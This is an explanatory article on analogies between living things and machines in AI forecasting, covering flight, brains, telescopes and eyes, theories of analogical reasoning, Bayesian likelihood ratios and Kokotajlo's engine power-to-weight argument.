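# Comparing biological and engineered systems in AI forecasting

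## Comparisons between living things and machines, and what they are used to argue

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from living things to machines. Aircraft fly without flapping, cars travel without legs, and telescopes detect faint stars without a retina. Some forecasters conclude from such cases that a machine could do intellectual work without resembling a human brain. Others use the brain, or the evolution that produced it, as evidence of how much computation AI will need, how hard it will be to build, or how it will behave. Both kinds of argument are about as old as the field, and both are easy to misuse because people who offer a one-line comparison seldom say which of these conclusions it is meant to support.

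### Where the standard examples come from

An early comparison with flight appears in Paul Armer's *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, a RAND Corporation paper of 30 September 1960 that the magazine *Datamation* printed in March 1963. Armer was answering people who thought machine intelligence was impossible. He argued that birds fly by natural law, so people who understood enough of that law could build something else that flew.

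Around 1964, an author at the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, pointed out that nobody rides a bicycle in an Olympic footrace, although a cyclist would win. The author suggested that a rule against mechanical help in chess would be a clue that computers were making progress (passage reproduced in Ptak, 2011). Chess federations later banned computer help.

Writers often mention the car only in passing, and they can get its history wrong. Futurism, arguing against attempts to copy the brain, said that the first cars were not based on horses and buggies and the first flying machines did not imitate bats, because people had tried both and the results were terrible. But Gottlieb Daimler's first four-wheeled car, built in 1886, was a horse carriage with an engine in it. The French engineer Clément Ader also modeled his early flying machines on bats, as Scienceline's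 *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017) recounts.

The comparison between machines thinking and submarines swimming comes from Dijkstra (1984), *The threats to computing science*, a conference keynote in Austin, Texas, and is usually quoted without that context. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, was complaining about the founders of his field. He thought John von Neumann's comparisons of computers with brains were wild enough for a medieval thinker, and that Alan Turing's question of whether machines can think was about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. He was dismissing Turing's question, not forecasting what machines would do. Later in the talk he attacks the "dogma" that machines can do whatever people do, better and cheaper, so his remark is poor support for the idea that machines will soon outthink people.

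The most careful work on the flight comparison came out of a dispute about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, traced his own use of the comparison to papers from 1987 and 1988. He argued that directly imitating birds had done little for aviation, and that AI should likewise stop taking human performance as its target. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same point as a joke in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, saying that no aeronautics text defines the field's goal as making a machine that pigeons would mistake for a pigeon.

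The fullest version is in Hayes and Ford's *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). A Turing test for flight would require a machine to move through the air exactly as a bird does, and no aircraft would pass. Aircraft can reach three times the speed of sound but cannot land on a branch. In Hayes and Ford's analogy, the psychology of thinking corresponds to the study of natural flight, AI to aeronautical engineering, and computer science to aerodynamics. Ford (2019) was more tentative about the last part, writing that perhaps computation is the air that gives lift to the wings of thought. That caution matters because engineers have a tested theory of lift that covers every wing, while nobody has an equally good theory of thought. Science News' *Mind-Expanding Machines* called Ford's position controversial within AI.

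Hayes and Ford were mainly arguing about the aims of AI research. They wanted researchers to build tools that amplify human thinking, as hydraulics amplify muscle, and to give up on building artificial people. The telescope fits that aim better than the aircraft does, since astronomers still do the looking. Whitby went further and thought it quite probable that nobody would ever build a machine able to pass the whole test, partly because nobody would have much use for one. But an argument that engineers don't need to copy people gives no reason to think they won't, and chatbots that imitate human writing have since found hundreds of millions of users.

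### The claim that AI need not resemble a brain

*The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a more recent and more precise version of the argument. A neuron, or nerve cell, needs about a millisecond to recover after it fires, because it has to move millions of potassium ions through its membrane. Someone who had seen only neurons might infer that every small computing element needs a similar recovery time. Transistors can switch at 800 gigahertz, about eight hundred million times as often. Processors on sale run at a few gigahertz, so the ratio in practice is in the millions, but the argument still holds. It is a good argument because it explains what causes the biological limit, and that cause has no counterpart in silicon.

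The supplement then extends the lesson to minds, arguing that people who knew in detail how an AI works would find most inferences from human minds as silly as expecting a robot arm to bleed. This step is weaker because, unlike with transistors, nobody knows how current AI systems work inside, as the supplement concedes. Nobody can yet tell which human traits lack a counterpart in them.

An obvious reply to this whole line of argument is that most current AI already borrows from the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), they accidentally laid the foundation for AI by doing so. A modern artificial neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that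 turns negative totals into zero. A neural network consists of many such units, with the outputs of some serving as inputs to others.

The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with the next example, for millions or billions of rounds. The network can learn to recognise a dog this way without a programmer describing what one looks like. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes computers that process millions of pictures until they can tell dogs from hats and cats, and presents this learning from examples as the main principle behind AI's success.

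Whether AI counts as "like a brain" depends on what else it is compared with. The essay *brains planes blimps and algorithms* uses the flight example to argue for similarity instead: aircraft differ from birds in many ways, but they are clearly more like birds than like blimps, since both have wings. The essay argues that AI is likewise more like a brain than like an "algorithm", which takes the place of the blimp. *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025) cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's view that human intelligence has been a bad model for machine learning. On this account, the model that worked was associative learning, the process by which a pigeon connects a signal or an action with what follows it, so AI does resemble something biological, but not human intelligence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun told the panel that Scienceline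 covered that one can take inspiration from biology without just copying it, which is sensible but doesn't specify what to take.

The claim that AI need not resemble a brain can't be judged true or false until someone specifies which feature of the brain is meant. Spikes, cells and potassium ions seem dispensable, but learning from large numbers of examples has so far been hard to do without.

### The brain and evolution as evidence about AI

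The opposite use is just as old. The British statistician Good (1962) wondered when people would be able to program a computer in ordinary typed language. He thought that programming techniques alone might not be enough, and that it might be necessary to build machines with "something of a biological" structure. People now give computers instructions in ordinary language, but the programs that make this possible are neural networks running on conventional chips, so it is hard to say whether Good's guess came true. This problem is typical when forecasters mention biology without specifying which part they mean.

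Arguments of this kind have since become more numerical, and they need a unit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. (Writers also use "FLOPS" or "FLOP/s" for a speed, operations per second, and confusing a speed with a total ruins a calculation.) A rough count is easy to make for a network that uses each weight once per example. Each weight costs one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, so training takes about six FLOP per weight per example. For a network with a billion weights and twenty billion fragments of text as its examples, that gives

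$$6 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \times 10^{10} = 1.2 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Forecasters want to know how much training compute transformative AI would require, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. No such system exists to measure, so some forecasters estimate how much computation a human brain performs, use that as a guide to the training compute required, and work out when somebody could afford it. Others use evolution, inferring how hard intelligence is to build from how long it took to evolve, or how AI systems will turn out from how humans did.

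### Holding both views at once

One person can make both uses of the comparison without contradiction, because the conclusions are different. People nonetheless often treat the two uses as opposing camps. A bird is evidence that something heavier than air can fly, and measuring it gives a figure for the energy that one working design uses. An aircraft is evidence that flight doesn't require feathers. Hayes and Ford, for example, rejected imitating birds as a goal and, in the same passage, called birds incredibly efficient flyers that aeronautical engineers still study.

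The same goes for the brain. Someone can think that AI does not need anything like a living cell and that the brain's computation is a reasonable first estimate of how much computation intelligent work takes. These views are compatible because whether a feature is necessary is a separate question from whether an amount of computation was enough in the one available case.

A forecaster who argues that AI may use methods quite unlike the brain's has no grounds for treating the brain's computation as a minimum, because one of those methods might need less. The brain's computation is better supported as an amount that would be enough, since the brain itself works with that amount. But it is enough only for people who have found a method as efficient as the brain's, and knowing the amount doesn't help predict how long finding one will take.

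### Evolution and engineering as searches

Either use relies on assumptions about where designs come from. Writers commonly describe both evolution and engineering as searches through possible designs. For evolution, "search" is a metaphor, because nobody is looking for anything. Organisms of one species vary, their offspring inherit part of the variation, and organisms whose traits suit their surroundings leave more offspring, so useful traits become common over many generations. Selection cannot favour a change for a benefit that would appear only ten changes later. Every intermediate form must also grow, feed itself and breed.

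Natural selection also does not favour speed or strength as such, only as far as they help an animal leave descendants. Big Think gives the example of an antelope with legs that could outrun any lion. The extra muscle would take resources from something else, such as milk for its young, and slightly slower antelopes with more milk would leave more offspring, so an antelope's top speed is a poor estimate of how fast legs can go.

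Engineers begin with a purpose. Science News' *Robots making robots, with some help* contrasts the blind process of evolution with an engineer who sets out to make a robot for welding metal or baking cookies. Engineers can scrap a design and start over, test one part alone and use materials that no cell can make. But they get far fewer trials than evolution had, and they are limited by their budgets and what they understand. A car can beat a horse on a road, but unlike the horse, it doesn't have to find its own fuel or reproduce.

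Designers can combine the two searches. The same Science News article describes researchers in Massachusetts who, hoping that what works for life might work for machines, got a robotic system to design and build other robots with minimal human help. One of these robots, Arrow, crept along a sandy surface. Training a neural network also combines the two. Engineers choose the network's layout and the error to reduce, and an automatic procedure finds the weights. Afterwards, the engineers cannot simply read off how the network does its job, whereas the Wright brothers knew much more about why their wing worked. "Engineered" therefore describes AI more loosely than it describes aircraft, and classifying AI as engineering because people build it is open to objection for that reason.

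### AI Impacts' plan to collect many cases

Picking examples is too easy. Someone who wants engineers to win will mention aircraft, and someone who wants nature to win can mention the liver. AI Impacts, an organisation that researches questions about the future of AI, proposed a remedy on 24 December 2019 in AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019). The plan was to take many problems on which both engineers and evolution would do better if they could, and to gather the best solutions of each kind with figures for their performance, over time where possible on the engineers' side. The list of candidates has thirty-two entries, among them flying, jumping, liver function, adhesiveness and storing energy. For each problem AI Impacts meant to answer five questions:

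1. How long do engineers take to reach half the performance of evolution's best design, to match it, to double it, to triple it and so on?
2. What does the curve of engineers' performance look like around the point where they first match evolution?
3. How efficient, per unit of energy or mass, are the first engineered solutions that match evolution's performance, compared with evolution's best?
4. Once engineers have an equally good solution, how long do they need to find a more efficient one?
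5. How similar in design are the engineers' first equally good solutions to evolution's best?

The fifth question is the old one about feathers. A consistent answer across many technologies would be some evidence about whether early human-level AI is likely to resemble a brain. The other four questions have the opposite use. The first two bear on how quickly AI might go from well below human ability to well above it, and the third and fourth bear on whether the first systems to match people would be expensive to run, and for how long.

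AI Impacts also said that the more alike the answers were across problems, the more strongly it would expect AI to follow the same pattern. This rule is reasonable, but the thirty-two entries overlap (flying and hovering, detecting sound and recording it), so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among thirty-two unrelated cases. A pattern that held for pumping blood and gripping things could also fail to hold for thinking.

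AI Impacts described the project as in progress and reported no overall results, though it gathered data on flight, one of the thirty-two problems.

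## Stating the comparison as an argument that can be tested

A collection of cases like the one AI Impacts planned is useful only if each case comes with a definite claim, and "aircraft don't flap" is not yet definite enough. Anyone arguing from it should first write down five things: the source (the better-known case the argument starts from, such as a bird), the target (the case the argument is about, such as an AI system), the known similarities, the known differences and the exact conclusion.

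Philosophers use much the same layout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument from analogy starts from the premises that S resembles T in certain known respects and that S has some further feature. It concludes that T has the same feature or a similar one, though this never follows with certainty. In 1785 Thomas Reid used such an argument for life on other planets. They orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and several have moons, so he thought it not unreasonable that they had inhabitants. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the planets' other properties that might matter.

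Mill's objection suggests also listing the facts about the source that, as far as anyone yet knows, may or may not have a counterpart in the target. John Maynard Keynes called this list the neutral analogy. It is long for brains and AI systems, and people who compare the two usually leave it out.

The standard argument from flight looks like this when written out:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Flight, which birds do in one way and aircraft in another |
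| Target | Intellectual work, which brains do in one way and AI systems might do in another |
| Known similarities | Evolution produced a working example before engineers did |
| Known differences | Engineers have a tested theory of lift, and nobody has an equally good theory of thought |
| Conclusion | An AI system can do intellectual work without (some feature of the brain) |

The source here is a pair, bird and aircraft, and the target is another pair. The gap in the last row is easy to miss when someone states the argument in one sentence.

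### Five conclusions

People draw at least five kinds of conclusion from living things:

1. Possibility: something can happen at all, such as flight by an object heavier than air.
2. Form: anything that does the job must have a certain feature, such as wings.
3. Cost: the job takes a certain amount of energy, material, computation or money.
4. Limits: nothing can do the job better than a certain level.
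5. Behaviour: the machine will act in a certain way, as when someone expects an AI system to cling to its existence because animals do.

A single bird shows that flight is possible, but not that it requires wings, because people would see a working bird whether or not other designs also worked. Someone who thinks wings are necessary needs to explain why wingless designs fail, and rockets fly without wings. The bird's energy use is specific to one design, and a machine of the same shape might need more or less. The fastest bird's speed is not an upper limit on how fast machines can fly. A flying machine also need not share a bird's other behaviour, such as building nests.

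A few inferences between the five are sound. If somebody has measured the resources a thing uses, the thing is possible. If a limit is real, anything beyond it is impossible. Forecasters go wrong with other inferences, such as the one from "evolution produced minds, so minds are possible" to "an artificial mind will want what evolved minds want". The first claim is about possibility, but the second is about behaviour, so it needs evidence about where wants come from.

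### What lets a property carry over

An analogy can't be judged just by counting similarities and subtracting differences. Mill's view might suggest such a rule, since he thought that every resemblance, unless known to be irrelevant, made the conclusion a little more probable. But the philosopher Peter Achinstein found a counterexample. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "has the same length as", applied to lines, share all their basic logical properties. For instance, in both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that lines of one length do too.

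Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed a stricter standard in 1966, with three conditions. First, the property to be carried over must be causally related, in the source, to the properties that the source and target share. Second, there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. Third, no essential difference between the source and target may have been found. The third condition explains why physicists gave up a useful analogy between heat and a flowing fluid after discovering that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

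Hesse's standard rules out some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he thought it would probably attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with attraction to pointed metal, but he claimed only a probability and proposed an experiment to test it.

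Paul Bartha's 2010 account covers cases like Franklin's. Whoever makes the argument must state the connection within the source, which may be a cause, a strong correlation, a function or a mathematical proof. There must then be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. The critical differences are the ones that affect the connection, so stating it shows which they are. For example, neurons recover slowly because they have to move ions. Transistors have no ions to move, so the slow recovery does not carry over to them, however many other properties the two share.

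The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in 1983 that a good analogy matches relations between things more than the features of each thing. An atom resembles the solar system because electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun, and it doesn't matter that the sun is hot and yellow. She gave most weight to relations that form a connected system, especially when higher-order relations such as causation link them. By her standard, a neural network's web-like appearance is a poor reason to compare it with a brain. A better reason is that in both, experience changes the strength of connections, and the changed connections alter later responses.

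But a close structural match can still mislead. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Because Mars is freezing today, it matches Antarctica more fully than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. Gentner's rule therefore gives more support to life on Mars now, even though cold makes life harder and ancient Mars was probably the better place for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rule ignores whether a shared factor helps or hinders.

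In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton gives up the search for a general rule. He thinks that each inference must be justified by its own local fact, true of both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon that grew until they joined the advancing sunlight, much as mountain tops on Earth catch the sun before the plains do. He relied on the fact that straight rays of sunlight were casting shadows in both places. From that fact and some geometry, he calculated that the highest lunar mountains were about four miles tall. The Earth was only a convenient example, and a face turning towards a lantern would have done as well.

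Engineers already treat analogies as facts to measure. In the Reynolds analogy, a fluid flowing through a pipe loses momentum and heat to the walls by the same mechanism, which gives the equation

$$\frac{f}{8} = St,$$

where $f$ is a measure of friction and $St$ (the Stanton number) is a measure of heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure, so engineers would like to calculate heat transfer from it. Measurements showed that the equation fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids, and holds only roughly for turbulent gases. They found that out without weighing up how similar heat and momentum are.

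Norton also thinks that a causal relation in the source is too weak a requirement. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that air carries sound and water carries waves. Light was also a wave, so they concluded that it had a medium, the ether. The causal relation was real for sound and water waves, but it didn't apply to light.

Bartha (2020) agreed with Norton that no universal formula exists, but argued that Norton's account covers only a restricted class of analogies. The account works best when people already know the fact that covers both cases. People compare AI with the brain largely because they lack such a fact, so Bartha's two conditions are more practical for that comparison, even though an argument that meets them is weaker than Galileo's.

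An argument would be as strong as Galileo's if it rested on a shared cause, meaning a law or mechanism that operates in both the source and the target and produces the property in question.

### Yudkowsky's essays on surface analogies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, made a similar demand of AI researchers in June 2008. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* he attacked people who expected a network to become intelligent because it was massively parallel, like a brain. He pointed out that earthworms have neurons too. A computer chip can add because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would do it, not because its beads of solder resemble the beads of an abacus.

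Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Failure By Analogy*, contains two useful tests. The first is to ask how shocked anyone could justifiably be if the prediction failed. Astronomers would be right to be astonished if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars, but nobody has much right to be surprised if a machine with flapping wings stays on the ground. The second is to make the argument again without mentioning the source. The Wright brothers could have told someone who had never seen a bird that their wing works by pushing air down. But someone who thinks $10^{17}$ operations per second will produce human-level intelligence, because a brain performs about that many, has no argument to offer a person who has never heard of brains.

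Restating an argument without mentioning the biological system is a good test of claims about form, resource requirements and limits, but it is too strict for claims about what is possible. Before anyone had a theory of lift, birds were the evidence that heavy things could fly, and this test would have excluded that evidence.

One of the 2008 examples has also become less convincing, as a later commenter on the essay noticed. Yudkowsky wrote that expecting a neural network to think made no more sense than building a computer in the shape of a little person and expecting it to walk. Neural networks now underlie nearly all the most capable AI systems. He was right that their resemblance to the brain proved nothing, but the two could still have shared a cause that nobody could name. Learning by adjusting many connections now looks like a fair candidate.

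The economist Robin Hanson objected to dividing features into deep and surface ones. *Abstraction, Not Analogy* compares a hammer with a mask of similar texture and colour. That likeness doesn't help in working out how hard the hammer would be to carry, but it is what matters when deciding whether to hang the hammer on a wall. So a writer has to state the conclusion before listing similarities. A list made to estimate the cost of AI may be worthless for predicting its behaviour.

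### The telescope and the eye

Suppose someone who knows a lot about eyes but has never seen a telescope wants to predict what a telescope could do. The eye is the source and the telescope is the target. Both admit light through a round opening and focus it on a light-sensitive surface. They differ in size and material, and a large telescope focuses light with a mirror, while the eye uses a cornea and a lens.

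They also have a shared cause. Light spreads out slightly when it passes through an opening, so the image of a star is a small disc with faint rings around it. When two stars are too close together, their discs merge. By the usual convention, called the Rayleigh criterion, an observer can just tell them apart when the centre of one disc falls on the first dark ring of the other. OpenStax's *Circular Apertures and Resolution* gives the angle between them as

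$$\theta = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda}{D},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $D$ is the diameter of the opening and the angle is in radians. One radian is about 206,265 arcseconds, and an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. For green light (550 nanometres) and a pupil that has opened to 7 millimetres in the dark,

$$\theta = 1.22 \times \frac{550 \times 10^{-9}}{7 \times 10^{-3}} = 9.6 \times 10^{-5}\ \text{radians} \approx 20\ \text{arcseconds}.$$

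The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Instrument | Diameter | Wavelength | Smallest angle in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, wide pupil | 7 mm | 550 nm | 20 arcseconds |
| Eye, narrow pupil | 2.5 mm | 550 nm | 55 arcseconds |
| Hubble Space Telescope | 2.4 m | 550 nm | 0.06 arcseconds |
| Arecibo radio telescope | 305 m | 21 cm | 173 arcseconds |

Real eyes do worse than 20 arcseconds. Someone with 20/20 vision can make out details of about 60 arcseconds. The eye's optics have irregularities that blur the image, and a wide pupil lets light through more of them. *Pharmacological Modulation of Pupil Size in Presbyopia* reports that, in one experiment, short-sighted people with corrected vision saw most sharply with pupils of 2 to 3 millimetres. At that width, diffraction alone limits them to between 46 and 69 arcseconds.

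The spacing of the retina's cones, the cells that detect fine detail in daylight, also limits acuity. Measurements in *Human foveal cone photoreceptor topography and its dependence on eye length* imply a best possible acuity of roughly 24 to 36 arcseconds, depending on the person. *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola* (Witten, Lukyanova and Harmening, 2024) separated this limit from the one set by the eye's optics by using adaptive optics, which cancels each eye's distortions. Sixteen people reported which way a tiny letter E was facing. Their limits ranged from 20.6 to 28.5 arcseconds, on average 18% finer than the spacing of their cones should have allowed. Small eye movements helped by sliding the image across the cones. The experiment used infrared light, and reading an E is a different task from separating two stars, so the match with the calculated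 20 arcseconds is only rough. The experiment does show that ordinary eyes lose a good deal of sharpness to poor optics.

Those numbers give quite different results for the five conclusions. For the conclusion about possibility, the eye shows that an opening and a light-sensitive surface are enough to form images of distant things, but the forecaster needs the formula to show that anything could see finer detail than an eye can.

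The comparison supports very few conclusions about form. The formula contains only a wavelength and a diameter, so fine resolution doesn't require lenses, retinas or living tissue. It does require width, and a conventional telescope must be about 2.4 metres across to separate stars 0.06 arcseconds apart in green light, no matter who builds it or what it is made of.

The formula has no term for money or energy, so it supports no conclusion about either. The resources a body uses to grow an eye don't indicate the price of a polished mirror in orbit. The formula also doesn't help predict the year somebody will build one.

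The formula is most useful for estimating limits. Hubble's mirror is 343 times as wide as the pupil, so the smallest angle it can resolve in theory is 343 times smaller. The forecaster can extrapolate this far beyond anything biology has produced because physicists have tested the formula on openings unrelated to eyes. The resemblance alone would not justify extending a trend so far past the largest animal eye. Arecibo's dish was more than 40,000 times as wide as a pupil, but its theoretical resolution was almost nine times coarser than the eye's, because the radio waves it collected were about 380,000 times longer than green light. A forecaster who relied on the pattern in animals, where bigger eyes see more finely, would have wrongly predicted superb resolution.

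Even a physical limit applies only under certain conditions. The Rayleigh criterion, which limits how fine a detail a microscope can resolve, assumes that the molecules being separated all shine at once. Microscopists have obtained much finer images, without breaking any law of optics, by controlling which molecules in a specimen give off light. This method led to the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

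The comparison fails completely for behaviour. Eyes keep moving even when a person stares at one point. Witten and colleagues found that within a few hundred milliseconds an eye tends to drift so that the image moves towards the most densely packed cones. Movement is useful partly because neurons in the visual system respond strongly to change. A telescope's detector has evenly spaced elements and can collect light from a motionless image for hours, so astronomers try to hold the telescope steady on its target. It would be a mistake to predict from the eye that a telescope should keep moving, because the telescope lacks the features that make movement useful to the eye.

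No formula of this kind yet covers both brains and AI systems, so arguments about the limits of AI are weaker than the one about telescopes.

### The likelihood ratio

Most comparisons have no formula behind them, and the forecaster has to ask whether an observed likeness or difference is evidence at all. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of new information, gives a way to check. Let $H$ be a hypothesis and $E$ an observation, and read $P(E \mid H)$ as the probability of $E$ if $H$ is true. In terms of odds, the rule is

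$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above one supports the hypothesis and a ratio below one counts against it. If the ratio is one, the observation isn't evidence either way, even if the likeness is striking.

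In an invented example, a forecaster gives a planned AI system a 20% chance of doing a certain job as well as people do, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Then she learns that the system is a neural network, "like the brain". If 95% of the systems that succeed at such jobs are neural networks, and so are 90% of those that fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The odds rise to 0.26 and the probability to 21%, so the likeness to the brain barely changes her forecast. Next, she learns that the system did well in a trial on unfamiliar examples of the job. If 60% of the neural networks that later succeed do well in such a trial, and 10% of those that later fail also do well, the likelihood ratio is 6. Her odds rise to about 1.6 and the probability to about 61%.

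The same check works for differences. An AI system has no blood supply, but the successful systems and the failures all lack one too, so the ratio is exactly 1. If brains would look this complex whether or not intelligence were hard to build, their complexity is no evidence that it is hard.

A forecaster also has to allow for people choosing examples that suit them. If an advocate could have found an impressive similarity whether or not the hypothesis was true, that similarity is only weak evidence for it. An example is stronger evidence if the person who chose it didn't yet know whether it would support the hypothesis.

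Finally, Bayes' rule is for updating on new information, and most facts in these comparisons are old. AI forecasters already know that brains exist and that aircraft don't flap their wings. An analogy can legitimately help someone choose a starting probability. But if a forecaster settled on 20% partly because human brains can do the job, she has already counted that evidence and can't update on it again.

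## Deciding whether a biological feature is needed: birds and aircraft

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021) responds to a common argument that we shouldn't expect transformative AI soon because the brain is enormously complex, scientists don't understand it, and it learns more efficiently than any machine. The essay argues that these facts are almost no evidence that AI is far off.

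AI forecaster Kokotajlo asks the reader to suppose that transformative AI required only a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long. He thinks human brains would look the same in that case, because evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs that people struggle to understand, even where a simple and wasteful design would suit human purposes almost as well or better.

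In terms of Bayes' rule, he is claiming that the brain's complexity has a likelihood ratio very close to one. Take a forecaster who gives even odds that transformative AI requires much of the brain's complexity. If it does, brains are certain to be complex. If it doesn't, but evolution would have made brains complex anyway 95% of the time, the ratio is 1/0.95 and her probability goes from 50% to 51%. If evolution would have done so only two times in three, the ratio is 1.5 and she ends up at 60%. So Kokotajlo needs good reasons to think that evolution would almost always have made brains like this. He gives five:

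1. Evolved creatures are generally complex and hard to understand, even where simple designs work. People built aircraft while they were still ignorant of basic facts about how birds fly, and engineers still lack a complete theory of flapping flight.
2. A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy, make the animal less mobile and make birth harder. The human brain already uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy, so the bigger one would nearly triple the total.
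3. An animal can't easily get ten times as much experience to learn from, because a longer childhood gives it more chances to be eaten or have an accident. Instincts are safer.
4. Selection acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations in any case, so clever refinements turn up at no extra cost.
5. An animal with a capable brain and no built-in drives might not reproduce. Perhaps most of the brain's complexity exists to give the animal suitable goals, and little of it to make the animal clever.

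The second and third reasons are the strongest, because they rest on constraints that animals face and a company with a data centre mostly doesn't. The fifth is a guess, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. The first draws on birds, which are also his main historical case, so a reader shouldn't count them as evidence twice. Even if all five hold, they only rebut an argument for a late date and don't show that a big, simple network would work.

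### What an objector has to show

The arguments that Kokotajlo rejects have the same pattern. The brain has some property X that seems important to how it works, nobody knows how to build an AI system with X, and X took a long time to evolve, so transformative AI isn't near. He thinks that an argument like this can become a good one if the objector also supports two premises:

1. X is probably necessary for transformative AI.
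2. Developers probably won't find out how to produce X soon after they can build large enough networks and train them for long enough.

The first premise would be false for many features of birds. Aircraft carry passengers without flapping their wings, and early aircraft used far more energy than birds do. The second premise can also be false, because developers can search for designs more efficiently than evolution did, borrow ideas from biology, or make the problem easier by using bigger networks and more training.

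A forecaster can estimate the probability of each premise and multiply the two. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that X is necessary and, if it is, a 50% chance that nobody will find it soon, she estimates a 30% chance that X holds AI back.

Many missing features that are each unlikely to block AI could still make it likely that at least one does. Ten features, each with an independent 10% chance of blocking AI, would give a 65% chance. But the chances aren't independent, because if large networks make one missing feature easy to supply, they probably make others easy too. And someone who already expected brains to have many features that AI lacks learns little from a list of them.

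### Engine power and bird muscle

Kokotajlo's essay contains a debate between two invented characters, Shorty and Longs, who argue about AI and then, in nearly the same words, about flying machines in the late 1800s. Shorty thinks the size of the network and the length of its training are what matter for AI. Once somebody can train a network as big as a human brain for a human lifetime, Shorty thinks human-level AI should be possible, and working out the details shouldn't take more than a few years. Shorty likewise thinks an engine's power for its weight is what matters for flight, and that a flying machine should follow within a few years of engines overtaking bird muscle. Longs replies that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce them.

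On flight, Kokotajlo concluded that Shorty was entirely correct. Before he had any data, he suspected that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft and found that its motor had a ratio close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, who collected figures for historical engines, mostly from before 1910, and plotted them by date. Power-to-weight rose over time, and the first powered flights came at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo interprets this to mean that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, although insight and experiment determined who invented it.

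Kokotajlo admits several gaps in the data. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines, though Kokotajlo is fairly confident they would have heard of an outstanding one. Many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses the engine made up about half of that weight, so those points should be roughly twice as high. The figure for birds comes from the muscles of one species, although Nanjajjar found no sign that other species differ much. Kokotajlo thinks the graph would look much the same even if the bird figure were off by a factor of two.

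A more serious weakness is that the graph contains only one success. Between 1880 and 1903 engines improved, but so did gliders and people's knowledge of wings, and a rising line for engines can't show how much each contributed to that success. To find out, a forecaster has to look at which problems were holding the inventors back.

### Cayley picks the right variable a century early

A bird's wing both holds the bird up and pushes it forward. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley separated the two jobs, so that a fixed surface could provide lift and something else could provide thrust. According to *George Cayley Founds Aerodynamics & Invents the Airplane*, this was the crucial step that let him abandon the centuries-old preoccupation with flapping machines. He drew some encouragement from large birds, which he had often seen skim along without moving their wings.

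In *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), Cayley wrote that the whole problem of flight was to make "a surface support a given weight by the application of power" to the air's resistance. He thought people lacked only an engine that produced more power for its weight than an animal's muscles. Cayley had thus identified Kokotajlo's variable, the ratio of power to weight, 94 years before the Wrights flew.

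But Cayley also thought such an engine was within reach. He estimated that a light steam engine of one horsepower, with fuel and water for an hour, would weigh between 153 and 163 pounds, about as much as one man, and do the work of six. He reasoned that it could lift five men as readily as Degen, a Viennese watchmaker, had reportedly lifted himself with strapped-on wings. The reports Cayley had read didn't mention that a balloon was carrying most of Degen's weight.

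Cayley's own example shows how far off he was. He calculated that a machine weighing 200 pounds with its pilot would stay up if something pulled it along at 35 feet per second with a force of 21 pounds. That takes

$$21 \times 35 = 735\ \text{foot-pounds per second} \approx 1.3\ \text{horsepower}.$$

By Cayley's estimate, a 1.3-horsepower engine would weigh more than 200 pounds, leaving no weight for the wings or the pilot. He hoped that larger wings at a shallower angle would need less power. In a later instalment of the paper, he conceded that he didn't have enough data on how much power birds use.

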